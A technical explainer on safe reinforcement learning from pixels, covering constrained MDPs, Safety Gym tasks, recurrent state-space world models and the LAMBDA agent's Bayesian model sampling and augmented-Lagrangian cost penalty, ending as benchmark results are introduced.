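# Safe reinforcement learning from camera images with learned latent world models

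## Learning a safe policy from camera images: the problem and the tools

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent gets an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful events, and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping total cost under a limit. In the camera-based version, the agent gets images but isn't told where the obstacles are. Agents built for this problem learn a latent world model, a network that compresses images into a small internal state and predicts how that state, the reward and the cost will change with each action. Most of them then practise inside the model, where collisions cause no real damage.

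The usual benchmark is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. In one of the easier tasks, PointGoal1, a small robot has to drive into a goal area, which moves somewhere else each time the robot reaches it. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive across them, but every step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on its total cost is 25. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, so memorising a route doesn't help. Camera-based agents get a 64×64-pixel colour image from the robot's viewpoint.

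Four agents matter most here. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presented LAMBDA in January 2022. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presented Safe SLAC that October. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) followed in July 2023, and *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) in October 2024.

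### A limit on average cost

All four start from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ for the length of an episode and $d$ for the cost limit. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

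The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything random: the layout, the physics, the policy's own choices.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, argues for limiting cost rather than subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Designers can't work out in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If it is too small, the agent stays unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn the task at all. A designer can state a limit directly, and the agent gains nothing by pushing cost far below it. The standard objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a hazard missing from it goes unpunished. Ray, Achiam and Amodei accepted this but replied that designers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule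 such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward does.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed it. A policy that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode satisfies it, and so does one that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. As and colleagues note that when costs are 0 or 1, the constraint can be read as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. That bound is only informative when the limit is well below 1. A limit of 25 implies only that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most 25, which is true of any probability. The strongest guarantee for single episodes comes from Markov's inequality, which implies that at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. Stricter formulations cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level,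 cap the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk), or set a separate limit for every state. The four agents all use the plain average.

The formula also constrains only the policy the agent ends up with, not the policies it tries during training. According to the ActSafe paper by As and colleagues, most earlier deep learning methods for CMDPs, including LAMBDA, relax the requirement of safe exploration and so do not ensure safety during learning.

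### What the camera leaves out

The CMDP as written assumes that the agent observes the full state of its surroundings. A forward-facing camera gives much less. A hazard behind the robot is out of the picture, and a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The partially observed version of the problem therefore separates the true state $x_t$ from the observation $o_t$, which the environment draws from a distribution that depends on $x_t$. The policy may use only what has come in so far:

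$$a_t\sim\pi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1}),\qquad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]<d .$$

Hogewind and colleagues use this form. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards but does not apply to the cost sum. A policy that takes the entire history as input is impractical, so agents instead give the policy a compact summary, which is the internal state of the world model.

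Missing information can make an agent fail a task. In PointPush1, the robot has to push a box into a goal area, but the box blocks the camera's view of the goal during the push. LAMBDA failed to learn the task. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent and changed nothing else, LAMBDA solved it safely, which is strong evidence that occlusion caused the failure. Missing information can also affect safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to choose the safe action. A summary of the history that is good enough for the task may therefore omit information the agent needs to stay within the safety limit.

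### Six tasks and three numbers

Safety Gym has eighteen tasks with constraints. Because training on all of them takes a lot of compute, Ray and colleagues recommended a set of six, called SG6, and much of the camera-based work reports results on it.

| Task | Robot | Aim | What costs 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point | reach a series of goal areas | entering hazards |
| PointGoal2 | Point | the same, in a much denser layout | entering hazards, touching vases |
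| PointButton1 | Point | press the highlighted button | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons |
| PointPush1 | Point | push a box into a goal area | entering hazards |
| CarGoal1 | Car | reach a series of goal areas | entering hazards |
| DoggoGoal1 | Doggo | reach a series of goal areas | entering hazards |

The Point robot turns with one motor and drives with another. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg, so it must learn to walk before safety matters much. Vases are small, fragile blocks. Gremlins are objects that move quickly, and they make PointButton1 the only one of the six tasks in which something dangerous can move into the robot.

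In the original Safety Gym experiments, the robots had no cameras, only joint and motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects objects through other objects. Scores from that paper are therefore for a rather different problem than scores from images. The successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), describes Safety Gym's support for images as rudimentary and adds more realistic visual tasks, including some set on building sites and race tracks.

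Three numbers summarize a training run. The return is the average total reward per episode, and the cost return is the average total cost per episode. The camera-based papers measure both in separate evaluation episodes, during which the agent does not learn. The cost rate is the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps, and it is the only one of the three that includes harm done during training. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit.

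The cost return and the cost rate can give different impressions of an agent's safety. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA's final policy had a cost return of 11.2, less than half the limit, but its cost rate over training was 0.034, which means an average cost of about 34 per episode. Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate does not distinguish a steady run from one that swings between very safe and very unsafe, and that a bad start can have little effect on the average over a long run.

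To combine results across tasks, each score is measured relative to that of an agent trained without constraints using PPO, a standard algorithm. The return and the cost rate are divided by PPO's values. For the cost return, the excess over the limit is divided by PPO's excess, so any policy at or under the limit scores zero. Every agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that keeps it, and returns and cost rates are compared only among agents that keep it. This rule is easy to apply when agents have trained for the same length of time, but published comparisons do not always meet that condition.

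### The recurrent state-space model

The world model in LAMBDA and SafeDreamer is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it as part of an agent called PlaNet, and it has since become the core of the Dreamer family. Its state has two parts, a deterministic vector $h_t$ and a random one $z_t$. In the notation of the third Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, and with a cost prediction added as in SafeDreamer, the model is

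$$\begin{aligned}
h_t&=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}) &&\text{recurrent state}\\
z_t&\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t) &&\text{encoder}\\
\hat z_t&\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t) &&\text{dynamics predictor}\\
\hat o_t,\hat r_t,\hat c_t&\sim p(\cdot\mid h_t,z_t) &&\text{prediction heads}
\end{aligned}$$

At each step of a real episode, the recurrent network $f$ combines the previous state with the last action to give the recurrent state $h_t$, which can retain information about a hazard that left the frame ten steps earlier. Before the new image arrives, the dynamics predictor uses $h_t$ alone to predict a distribution over the random state $z_t$. Once the image arrives, the encoder computes its own distribution over $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the image. Small networks called heads then use the model state $s_t=(h_t,z_t)$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and the cost. PlaNet compressed an image of 12,288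 numbers into a random state of 30 numbers, alongside a recurrent state of 200.

In the PlaNet experiments, Hafner and colleagues compared the full model with versions that had only the deterministic path or only the random path, on six control tasks. The version with only the random path had trouble remembering things across steps, and the agent using only the deterministic path did not learn at all.

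Training fits all these networks together on sequences of stored experience. Write $q_t$ for the encoder's distribution and $p_t$ for the dynamics predictor's. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\Big(-\ln p(o_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid s_t)+\beta_{1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t\big]+\beta_{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\big]\Big).$$

The first three terms train the heads to assign high probability to the image, reward and cost that occurred. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another, and both KL terms bring the encoder and the predictor closer together. The operator sg blocks the gradient, so the $\beta_1$ term trains the predictor to anticipate the encoder, while the $\beta_2$ term moves the encoder towards states that are easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues set $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0.1$,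 so the predictor adapts more than the encoder. They also switch off each KL term once it falls below a small floor, because otherwise the model could make its states perfectly predictable by discarding the information in the image.

The latent state may drop information that the agent needs to act safely. Only the cost term in the loss singles out hazards, and a hazard may cover only a few pixels. Wang and colleagues list missing hazard information among the risks of latent models, and note that it is hard to detect by inspecting the state. SafeDreamer's ablations are consistent with this concern, since Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state both had a large effect on how far the agent could reduce cost.

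### Imagined rollouts and critics

Once trained, the model can run without a camera. An imagined rollout starts from a state that the model has inferred from past experience, as *Dream to Control* (2019) describes for the first Dreamer. The policy picks an action for that state, $f$ computes the next $h$, the dynamics predictor samples the next $z$ in place of the encoder, and the heads predict the reward and cost. The loop then repeats. Because no step requires an image, rollouts take little enough compute to produce in bulk. With LAMBDA's settings, the model generates about 12 million imagined steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps.

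The main reason to use a world model in safe learning is that the agent needs fewer real collisions to learn about hazards. Ray and colleagues observed that an agent without a model or a store of past experience has to keep running into hazards to keep learning about them. An agent with a model can replay and vary a handful of real collisions. LAMBDA, from As and colleagues, trained for one or two million steps per task, while the model-free baselines took 10 million, or 100 million for the Doggo robot.

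Errors build up as a rollout gets longer, so LAMBDA and SafeDreamer stop at 15 steps. Most of the episode lies beyond that. To cover it the agent trains critics, networks that estimate the future reward or cost of following the current policy from a given state. A cost critic $V_c$ learns from targets that mix the costs predicted within the rollout with its own estimates. The recipe is TD($\lambda$), and for a rollout of length $H$ it reads

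$$C^\lambda_t=\hat c_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V_c(s_{t+1})+\lambda\,C^\lambda_{t+1}\big),\qquad C^\lambda_H=V_c(s_H).$$

At $\lambda=0$, the target is one predicted cost plus the critic's estimate of the remaining costs. This target has low variance but inherits any bias in the critic. At $\lambda=1$, the target adds up all the predicted costs in the rollout and uses the critic's estimate only at the end. LAMBDA uses $\lambda=0.95$, close to the second case. The reward critic works the same way.

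The cost limit of 25 applies to a plain sum over 1,000 steps, while the critic estimates a discounted sum, so comparing the two requires a conversion. With the cost discount of 0.995 that LAMBDA and Safe SLAC use, a policy that reaches the limit exactly and spreads its cost evenly has a discounted future cost of about 5.

### Two ways to use the model

Background planning uses imagined rollouts during training. The agent generates many of them, scores them with the critics and uses the scores to improve the policy. LAMBDA and the first Dreamer do this by differentiating through the world model, which gives the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise imagined reward. When the robot acts, the policy maps the current state to an action without searching.

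Online planning searches for a good action sequence at every decision. PlaNet has no policy network and plans with the cross-entropy method. It draws 1,000 random action sequences of 12 steps, scores each in the world model, keeps the best 100, and draws new sequences around those. It does this for ten rounds, so choosing one action takes 10,000 imagined rollouts. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting sequence, because the next image may change which plan is best.

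Without critics, a planner considers only outcomes within its horizon. As and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing LAMBDA's learned policy with a cross-entropy planner that used the same world model and rejected unsafe action sequences, but had no critics. It did considerably worse. They report that when the goal was out of view, the planner failed to find it, whereas LAMBDA's policy typically turned the robot until the goal appeared. Turning brings no reward within a few steps, so a planner with a short horizon does not favor it. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the critics from that of the search. A planner with critics at the end of its horizon, like the one SafeDreamer later used, would be a fairer comparison.

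Both methods are vulnerable to errors in the model. Wang and colleagues stress that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so a small error can steer the agent towards actions where the model is wrong. In online planning, the error affects the search for actions, while in background planning it affects the policy, which can stay biased after the model is no longer used to choose actions.

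### The Lagrange multiplier

Neither kind of planning enforces a cost limit by itself. The common tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda_p\ge 0$ on cost (the subscript keeps it apart from the $\lambda$ of TD($\lambda$)). It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda_p\ge 0}\;\;J_r(\pi)-\lambda_p\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The two problems match because the inner minimisation over $\lambda_p$ gives any policy that breaks the limit a score of minus infinity. For such a policy, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda_p$ lowers the whole expression without bound. If the policy keeps the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda_p=0$, and the score is the return. Maximising over policies then picks the highest return among those that keep the limit.

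In practice the agent improves the policy a little using the current weight, then updates the weight by $\lambda_p\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_p+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose episodes cost 40 against a limit of 25, and $\eta$ is 0.01. At that cost the weight rises by 0.15 per update, and it keeps rising until the cost falls to 25. Below 25 the weight shrinks, so policy updates put more emphasis on reward again.

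The rule reacts to violations only after they happen, so it offers no protection early in training, when the weight is still small. If the weight changes too slowly, violations continue, and if it changes too quickly, it can overshoot and keep the agent from doing the task. LAMBDA smooths the updates with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty, and one variant of SafeDreamer sets the weight with a PID controller, a feedback rule from control engineering.

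Even the plain Lagrangian method keeps to the cost limit fairly well. On Safety Gym's eighteen constrained tasks, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average excess cost under 3% of unconstrained PPO's, but it earned only 24% of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recomputes its penalty at each update, had 78% of the return and 59% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues caution that they tuned all of these methods by hand and did not fully optimize any of them.

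All of this depends on a reasonably accurate estimate of $J_c$. If the world model used for the estimate is wrong about a hazard, the weight can settle at a value that seems adequate while the real robot drives through the hazard.

### Chance and ignorance

A model might be unsure what happens next for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine how the environment behaves, and it shrinks as data comes in. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) notes that a model with infinite data could have no epistemic uncertainty left, though no real system reaches that point. In ActSafe, As and colleagues model the next state as an unknown function of the state and action plus a noise term. The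 noise is aleatoric, and the agent's uncertainty about the function is epistemic.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the RSSM's random state captures uncertainty, but this covers only aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about what the camera does not show. For example, there may be a hazard just outside the frame. Because the layout changes every episode, the model cannot learn from training whether a hazard is there this time, and the robot has to turn to find out. The model cannot distinguish this from chance, so a well-trained dynamics predictor spreads its probability over both possibilities. Hafner and colleagues suggested that PlaNet may have failed without the random part because the tasks may look random to an agent that cannot observe the full starting state.

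The dynamics predictor's spread is not a reliable sign of missing data, because the predictor learns that spread only from situations in the stored data. In a situation unlike any of them, it still outputs a distribution, which may be narrow and wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), whose agent PETS made the distinction between randomness and lack of data familiar in robot control, warns that a network which outputs a distribution "should not be confused with Bayesian inference".

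The variance of a predicted cost makes the gap precise. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the model, and suppose that the data leave several values of $\theta$ plausible. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat c]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[\hat c\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[\hat c\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Suppose two models predict the probability that the next step will be unsafe. If both predict one half, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, the average prediction and the total variance are the same as before, but all of the variance is epistemic, and visiting that spot once would show which model is right. A single trained model has only one $\theta$, so its epistemic variance is zero regardless of its training data.

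Measuring epistemic uncertainty takes more than one model. PETS trains several copies of a model separately, called an ensemble, and measures how much they disagree. Doing this with a large RSSM takes a lot of memory and computing time, so LAMBDA draws its models from one training run instead.

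## LAMBDA: planning against several sampled world models

LAMBDA (Lagrangian Model-Based Agent) keeps most of the first Dreamer. It trains an RSSM on stored experience, generates 15-step imagined rollouts, and uses them to improve a policy, a reward critic and a cost critic. Unlike Dreamer, which uses a single world model, LAMBDA samples five versions that all fit the data reasonably well and takes the highest of their cost estimates as the policy's cost.

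Training starts with a small amount of data from a random policy. The agent then repeatedly updates the world model on stored sequences, infers latent states from them, starts imagined rollouts from those states, and updates the policy, the critics and the Lagrange multiplier. After a set number of these updates, the agent runs the robot for a new episode and adds it to the stored data.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

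Write $\mathcal P$ for the set of world models that the data leave plausible, and $J_r(\pi,\theta)$ and $J_c(\pi,\theta)$ for the total reward and cost that policy $\pi$ would get if the model with weights $\theta$ were true. As and colleagues set out to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\max_{\theta\in\mathcal P} J_r(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\theta\in\mathcal P} J_c(\pi,\theta)\le d .$$

If the true environment belongs to $\mathcal P$, its cost is among those the constraint maximizes over, so a policy that satisfies the constraint also stays within the cost limit in that environment. Planning with a single model gives no such assurance, since an error in the model can make an unsafe policy look safe.

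The same operation on the reward instead encourages exploration. A policy that would get a high reward under some plausible model is worth trying, because it either does get a high reward or produces data that rule out that model. This old idea in reinforcement learning is usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Optimism about cost would be dangerous, because the robot would discover its mistake by colliding with something.

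Neither maximum can be computed directly, because a large neural network has too many plausible parameter settings to list. LAMBDA therefore needs a way to sample a few of them.

### Drawing models from one training run

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. A Bayesian approach instead estimates a posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, and samples models from it. LAMBDA approximates the posterior with SWAG (SWA-Gaussian), a method from *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019).

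SWAG relies on the path that the weights take during training. If the learning rate stays fairly high, the weights do not settle at one point but wander around a region of good solutions. SWAG records where they go. It keeps a running average of the weights, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$, and a running average of their squares, which together give a variance for every individual weight, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$. It also stores the last $K$ deviations from the running average as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. These columns capture how weights move together, which the individual variances miss. To get a new model, SWAG draws two vectors of standard normal noise, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes

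$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2 .$$

Both noise terms contain the variance of the weights, so the factors of $1/\sqrt2$ keep the formula from counting it twice.

Maddox and colleagues start with a trained network and a fixed dataset. LAMBDA starts with neither, because its dataset grows as it learns. It updates the running average of the weights throughout training and uses a cyclic learning rate, which rises and falls repeatedly, to keep the weights changing. For each policy update, the agent samples five models from the resulting distribution.

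An ensemble of five would mean training five RSSMs on every batch of images, each with its own encoder and decoder, whereas SWAG trains only one. Maddox and colleagues say SWAG adds almost no computation, since it only updates a few averages occasionally. It needs much more storage than an ensemble of five because it keeps $K+2$ extra copies of the weights, or 22 for $K=20$, but these can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor.

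SWAG limits how much LAMBDA's five models can vary. Maddox and colleagues found the posterior to be roughly Gaussian within one basin of attraction, the region around a single solution reached by training, so all five models come from the neighbourhood of the same solution. Networks trained separately from different starting points can end up in different basins, and their predictions can differ more where data are scarce. If every network near LAMBDA's solution mistakes a vase for floor, all five samples will make the same mistake, and taking the worst of them won't help. Maddox and colleagues also tested SWAG mainly on image classification with fixed datasets, a setting quite different from LAMBDA's, where the model is recurrent and its training data depend on its own policy.

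The agent's creators seem to have had doubts about SWAG too. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) replaced it with an ensemble in a successor agent, and cited better uncertainty estimates as one reason the new agent trained more safely.

### Five rollouts and two maxima

Algorithm 1 in the LAMBDA paper takes one latent state inferred from past experience and goes through the following steps.

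1. Draw a set of weights $\theta$ from the SWAG distribution.
2. Starting at the given state, let the policy act in the model with those weights for 15 steps. The weights stay the same for the whole rollout.
3. Use the predicted rewards and costs, along with the two critics, to compute a reward value and a cost value for the rollout.
4. Repeat until there are five reward values and five cost values.
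5. Return the largest reward value and the largest cost value.

Keeping the weights fixed within a rollout lets a sampled model's errors accumulate. If the model predicts slightly sharper turns than the robot really makes, the error acts in the same direction at each step and can carry the imagined robot well off course. Drawing new weights at every step would let such errors partly cancel, and the five rollouts would be too similar.

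The agent takes the two maxima separately. The invented example below gives costs on the scale of a full episode for easy comparison with the limit of 25.

| Sampled model | Reward value | Cost value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 21 |
| 3 | 11 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 27 |
| 5 | 12 | 30 |

LAMBDA would use a reward of 14, from model 2, and a cost of 30, from model 5. No single model predicts both numbers. This is intended, since the formula above maximises over $\theta$ twice, once for reward and once for cost. According to the description that accompanies the code, *LAMBDA*, the agent uses the optimistic sequences to learn the task and the pessimistic ones to learn to keep to the safety limits.

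The algorithm runs from one state at a time, so the worst model can also change from state to state. For example, model 5 may predict the highest cost near a vase, and model 1 in a narrow gap. The average of these worst-case costs over many starting states is at least as high as the average cost under any one of the five models, so in this respect LAMBDA is more cautious than its formula requires.

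### How much protection a maximum of five gives

For several reasons, the maximum is not an upper confidence bound, which is a value that the true cost exceeds only with some small, known probability.

The five values differ partly by chance, because each comes from one rollout with random draws from the dynamics predictor and the policy. They would differ even if the data had determined the model completely and all five sampled models were identical. For normally distributed values, the largest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The costs in the table have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of about 4.7, so five rollouts of a single model with that mean and spread would have an average maximum of about 29.5. The table's maximum is 30, so we can't tell from the five numbers alone whether the models disagree or only the random draws differed.

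The maximum therefore mixes epistemic with aleatoric variation, and only the epistemic part shrinks as data come in. In a task with a lot of randomness, or one where the camera often misses what is coming, LAMBDA keeps a safety margin however much it has learned. Some designers might want this margin against chance, but the stated aim was to guard against epistemic uncertainty. Averaging several rollouts per model before taking the maximum would remove most of the chance variation but take several times more computation.

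The maximum over five samples can also underestimate the true cost. Even if SWAG drew exactly from the correct posterior and the rollouts had no noise, the true cost would be a sixth draw from the same distribution, so it would exceed all five samples one time in six. Sampling more models would make the maximum more pessimistic, but there is no obvious right number. Because SWAG's draws are approximate and come from one basin of the loss, it is unknown how often the true cost exceeds the maximum in practice.

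Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples a real guarantee would take. As and Krause, two of LAMBDA's authors, are also authors of this paper, and its verdict on the earlier agent is frank: the worst-case problem is generally intractable, and heuristic approximations to it give up the theoretical guarantees. Their own analysis assumes that the unknown dynamics are a smooth function of state and action and that the agent draws samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts a probability distribution directly over functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of $M$ samples lies within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere if

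$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_x\left(\frac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}\big)} .$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates, $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics may be from the initial guess, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the tolerance $\zeta$ gets tighter. The exponential is a lower bound on the chance that a single draw is close enough. For illustration, if $\frac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, a system with one state coordinate needs 59 samples and a system with five needs about 9.8 million. For five samples to suffice at the same $\delta$, each draw would need at least a 45% chance of being close to the truth everywhere.

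Vignola and colleagues stress that this is a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples are enough for safe policies in practice. Their setting is also simpler than LAMBDA's, since their agent observes the full state. The bound therefore doesn't show that five samples are too few to be useful. As and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by comparing LAMBDA with a greedy version that omits the optimistic and pessimistic maxima.

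### From the cost estimate to a penalty

The pessimistic cost now has to influence the policy. LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian for this. Write $\Delta=J_c-d$ for the amount by which estimated cost exceeds the limit. The plain Lagrangian's inner minimisation drops from the full return to minus infinity at the limit, and gradient methods can't do much with a cliff like that. The augmented version discourages the multiplier from moving far from its current value $\bar\lambda$ in one update:

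$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda_p\ge0}\;J_r-\lambda_p\Delta+\frac{1}{2\mu}\,(\lambda_p-\bar\lambda)^2 .$$

The number $\mu>0$ sets how much movement is allowed. For a fixed policy, the inner problem is a parabola in $\lambda_p$. Its derivative, $-\Delta+(\lambda_p-\bar\lambda)/\mu$, is zero at $\lambda_p=\bar\lambda+\mu\Delta$. If that value is non-negative, substituting it back gives

$$J_r-(\bar\lambda+\mu\Delta)\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2\;=\;J_r-\big(\bar\lambda\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2\big).$$

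If it is negative, the best allowed choice is $\lambda_p=0$, and only the constant $\bar\lambda^2/(2\mu)$ remains. The policy therefore maximises $J_r-\Psi$, where

$$\Psi=\begin{cases}\bar\lambda\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if }\bar\lambda+\mu\Delta\ge0,\\[2pt] -\bar\lambda^2/(2\mu) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \bar\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\bar\lambda+\mu\Delta).$$

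The multiplier follows the ordinary update rule, with $\mu$ as the step size. The function $\Psi$ adds a quadratic term that penalizes a large violation immediately, before the multiplier has grown.

Two slips in the paper matter for reimplementing the agent. In the paper, As and colleagues print the extra term with $1/\mu$, but their penalty and update rule follow only from $1/(2\mu)$. They also say that $\mu$ never decreases, but they list a penalty factor of $10^{-5}$, and multiplying $\mu$ by that would shrink it to almost nothing. Presumably $\mu$ grows by that fraction at each update.

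Take the five invented costs again, with $d=25$, $\bar\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$. An agent that uses the maximum has $\Delta=5$, so

$$\Psi=0.1\times5+0.005\times25=0.625 .$$

An agent that uses the mean of 24 has $\Delta=-1$, and

$$\Psi=0.1\times(-1)+0.005\times1=-0.095 .$$

The same five rollouts produce a penalty under the maximum and a small bonus under the mean. The effect on later updates is larger. The multiplier rises to 0.15 under the maximum and falls to 0.09 under the mean. If the estimates and $\mu$ stayed the same for ten updates, it would reach 0.6 under the maximum and zero under the mean.

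With these settings, the flat branch of $\Psi$ applies when the estimated cost is more than $\bar\lambda/\mu=10$ below the limit. A policy with an estimated cost under 15 therefore gains nothing from lowering it further, and its updates depend only on reward.

The cost estimate that enters $\Psi$ and the limit of 25 are on different scales, but As and colleagues do not explain how the agent converts one into the other. The estimate is discounted future cost, averaged over the 15 steps of the rollout. The limit is a plain sum over 1,000 steps and corresponds to a discounted future cost of only about 5. If the agent compared the raw discounted value with 25, it would tolerate 125 unsafe steps per episode. LAMBDA ended up under 25 on every task in the benchmark, so the implementation very probably rescales one of the two numbers.

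### How the policy learns from the rollouts

LAMBDA differentiates through the world model, as the first Dreamer does. A random draw can't be differentiated directly, so the usual method is to draw the noise first and treat it as a fixed input. An action is then the policy's mean plus its spread times a given number $\varepsilon$, and the random part of the latent state is computed the same way. With the noise fixed, the next state is a differentiable function of the current state and action, so the chain rule can be applied through all 15 steps back to the policy's parameters $\xi$.

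Each maximum passes on the gradient of the rollout that won and ignores the other four. In the example, the policy would therefore move in the direction

$$\nabla_\xi J_r^{(\text{model }2)}-0.15\,\nabla_\xi J_c^{(\text{model }5)},$$

where 0.15 is $\bar\lambda+\mu\Delta$, the slope of the penalty at the estimated cost. Models 1, 3 and 4 have no influence on this update. Since the agent draws new models for every update, however, the policy meets many more than five of them over a training run.

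In Safety Gym a step is either safe or unsafe, so the true cost jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. As and colleagues therefore train the cost head as a classifier that outputs the probability of an unsafe step, which changes smoothly as the robot nears a hazard. Unsafe steps are also rare. For a policy at the cost limit, they make up one step in forty, so a classifier that always predicted "safe" would be right 97.5% of the time but useless. To correct for this, they give unsafe steps extra weight in the classifier's loss.

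The extra weight comes with a side effect that simple algebra brings out. A classifier that weights unsafe examples by a factor $w$ and faces a true probability $p$ minimises its loss by outputting

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

If we arbitrarily choose $w=10$, then $p=0.025$ gives an output of about 0.2, eight times too high. The distortion almost vanishes when the latent state makes it clear whether the robot is inside a hazard, because $p$ is then close to 0 or 1. It is largest in uncertain cases, such as when a hazard is half out of view. So LAMBDA probably has a second source of pessimism, unrelated to the five sampled models. This may partly explain why its final policy on PointGoal1 incurred less than half the allowed cost.

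Most of the cost estimate comes from the cost critic, because LAMBDA imagines only 15 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If a policy spreads its cost evenly and the critic is accurate, then with LAMBDA's discount of 0.995 and TD($\lambda$) parameter of 0.95, the predicted costs of those steps supply about 5% of the target for the first state in the rollout. Relying on the critic limits how much uncertainty the posterior can capture, because all five sampled models share one cost critic. The models can predict that the robot will reach different states, but LAMBDA does not represent uncertainty about the critic's values for those states.

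The planner that As and colleagues built without critics performed poorly, which also fits a heavy reliance on critics. Under the assumptions above, it would have left out more than nine tenths of the discounted future cost of a typical state and nearly all the reward for finding a distant goal. Such a short-sighted planner can avoid a hazard right in front of the robot, but it cannot account for a route that leads into a cluttered corner thirty steps later.

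### Scores on the six tasks

As and colleagues trained LAMBDA on the six SG6 tasks, with five random seeds per task, and compared it with three model-free baselines. PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization) each used a Lagrange multiplier on cost, and the third baseline was CPO. All three used simulated lidar instead of images.

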